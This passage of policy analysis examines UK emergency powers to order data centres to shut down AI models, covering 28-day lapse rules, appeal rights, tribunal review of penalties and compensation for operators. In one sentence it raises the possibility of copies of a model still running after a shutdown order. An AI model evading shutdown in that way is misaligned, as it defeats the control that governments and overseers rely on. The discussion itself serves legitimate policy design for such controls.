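How well an expiry date limits emergency powers depends on how the law counts the days and what happens afterwards. Under the British government's September amendments, urgent regulations, which specify who can receive directions, lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approve them. Parliamentary breaks of more than four days don't count, so regulations made just before a four-week recess could last eight weeks without a vote. When the regulations lapse, anything ministers have already done under them stays valid.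 A stricter law could end the directions when the regulations lapse.

Judges could review an order within days without slowing the first response, as long as the operator had to comply while the case was under way. A right of appeal against shutdown orders would protect companies better than ordinary judicial review alone, in which judges mainly consider whether the minister acted lawfully. Clement-Jones proposed a similar appeal in a separate amendment on penalties for companies that disobey national-security directions. The amendment would let a tribunal decide whether a penalty was right, and it provides for secret evidence. In an appeal against a shutdown order, the judges would also need technical advice to assess a claim that copies of a model were still running.

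Compensation could even speed up the response, because a data-centre operator that knew the government would cover its losses would have less reason to argue before disconnecting a customer. Ministers would also have a reason to try the smallest effective measure first, since suspending one account would cost the government far less than shutting down the whole data centre.
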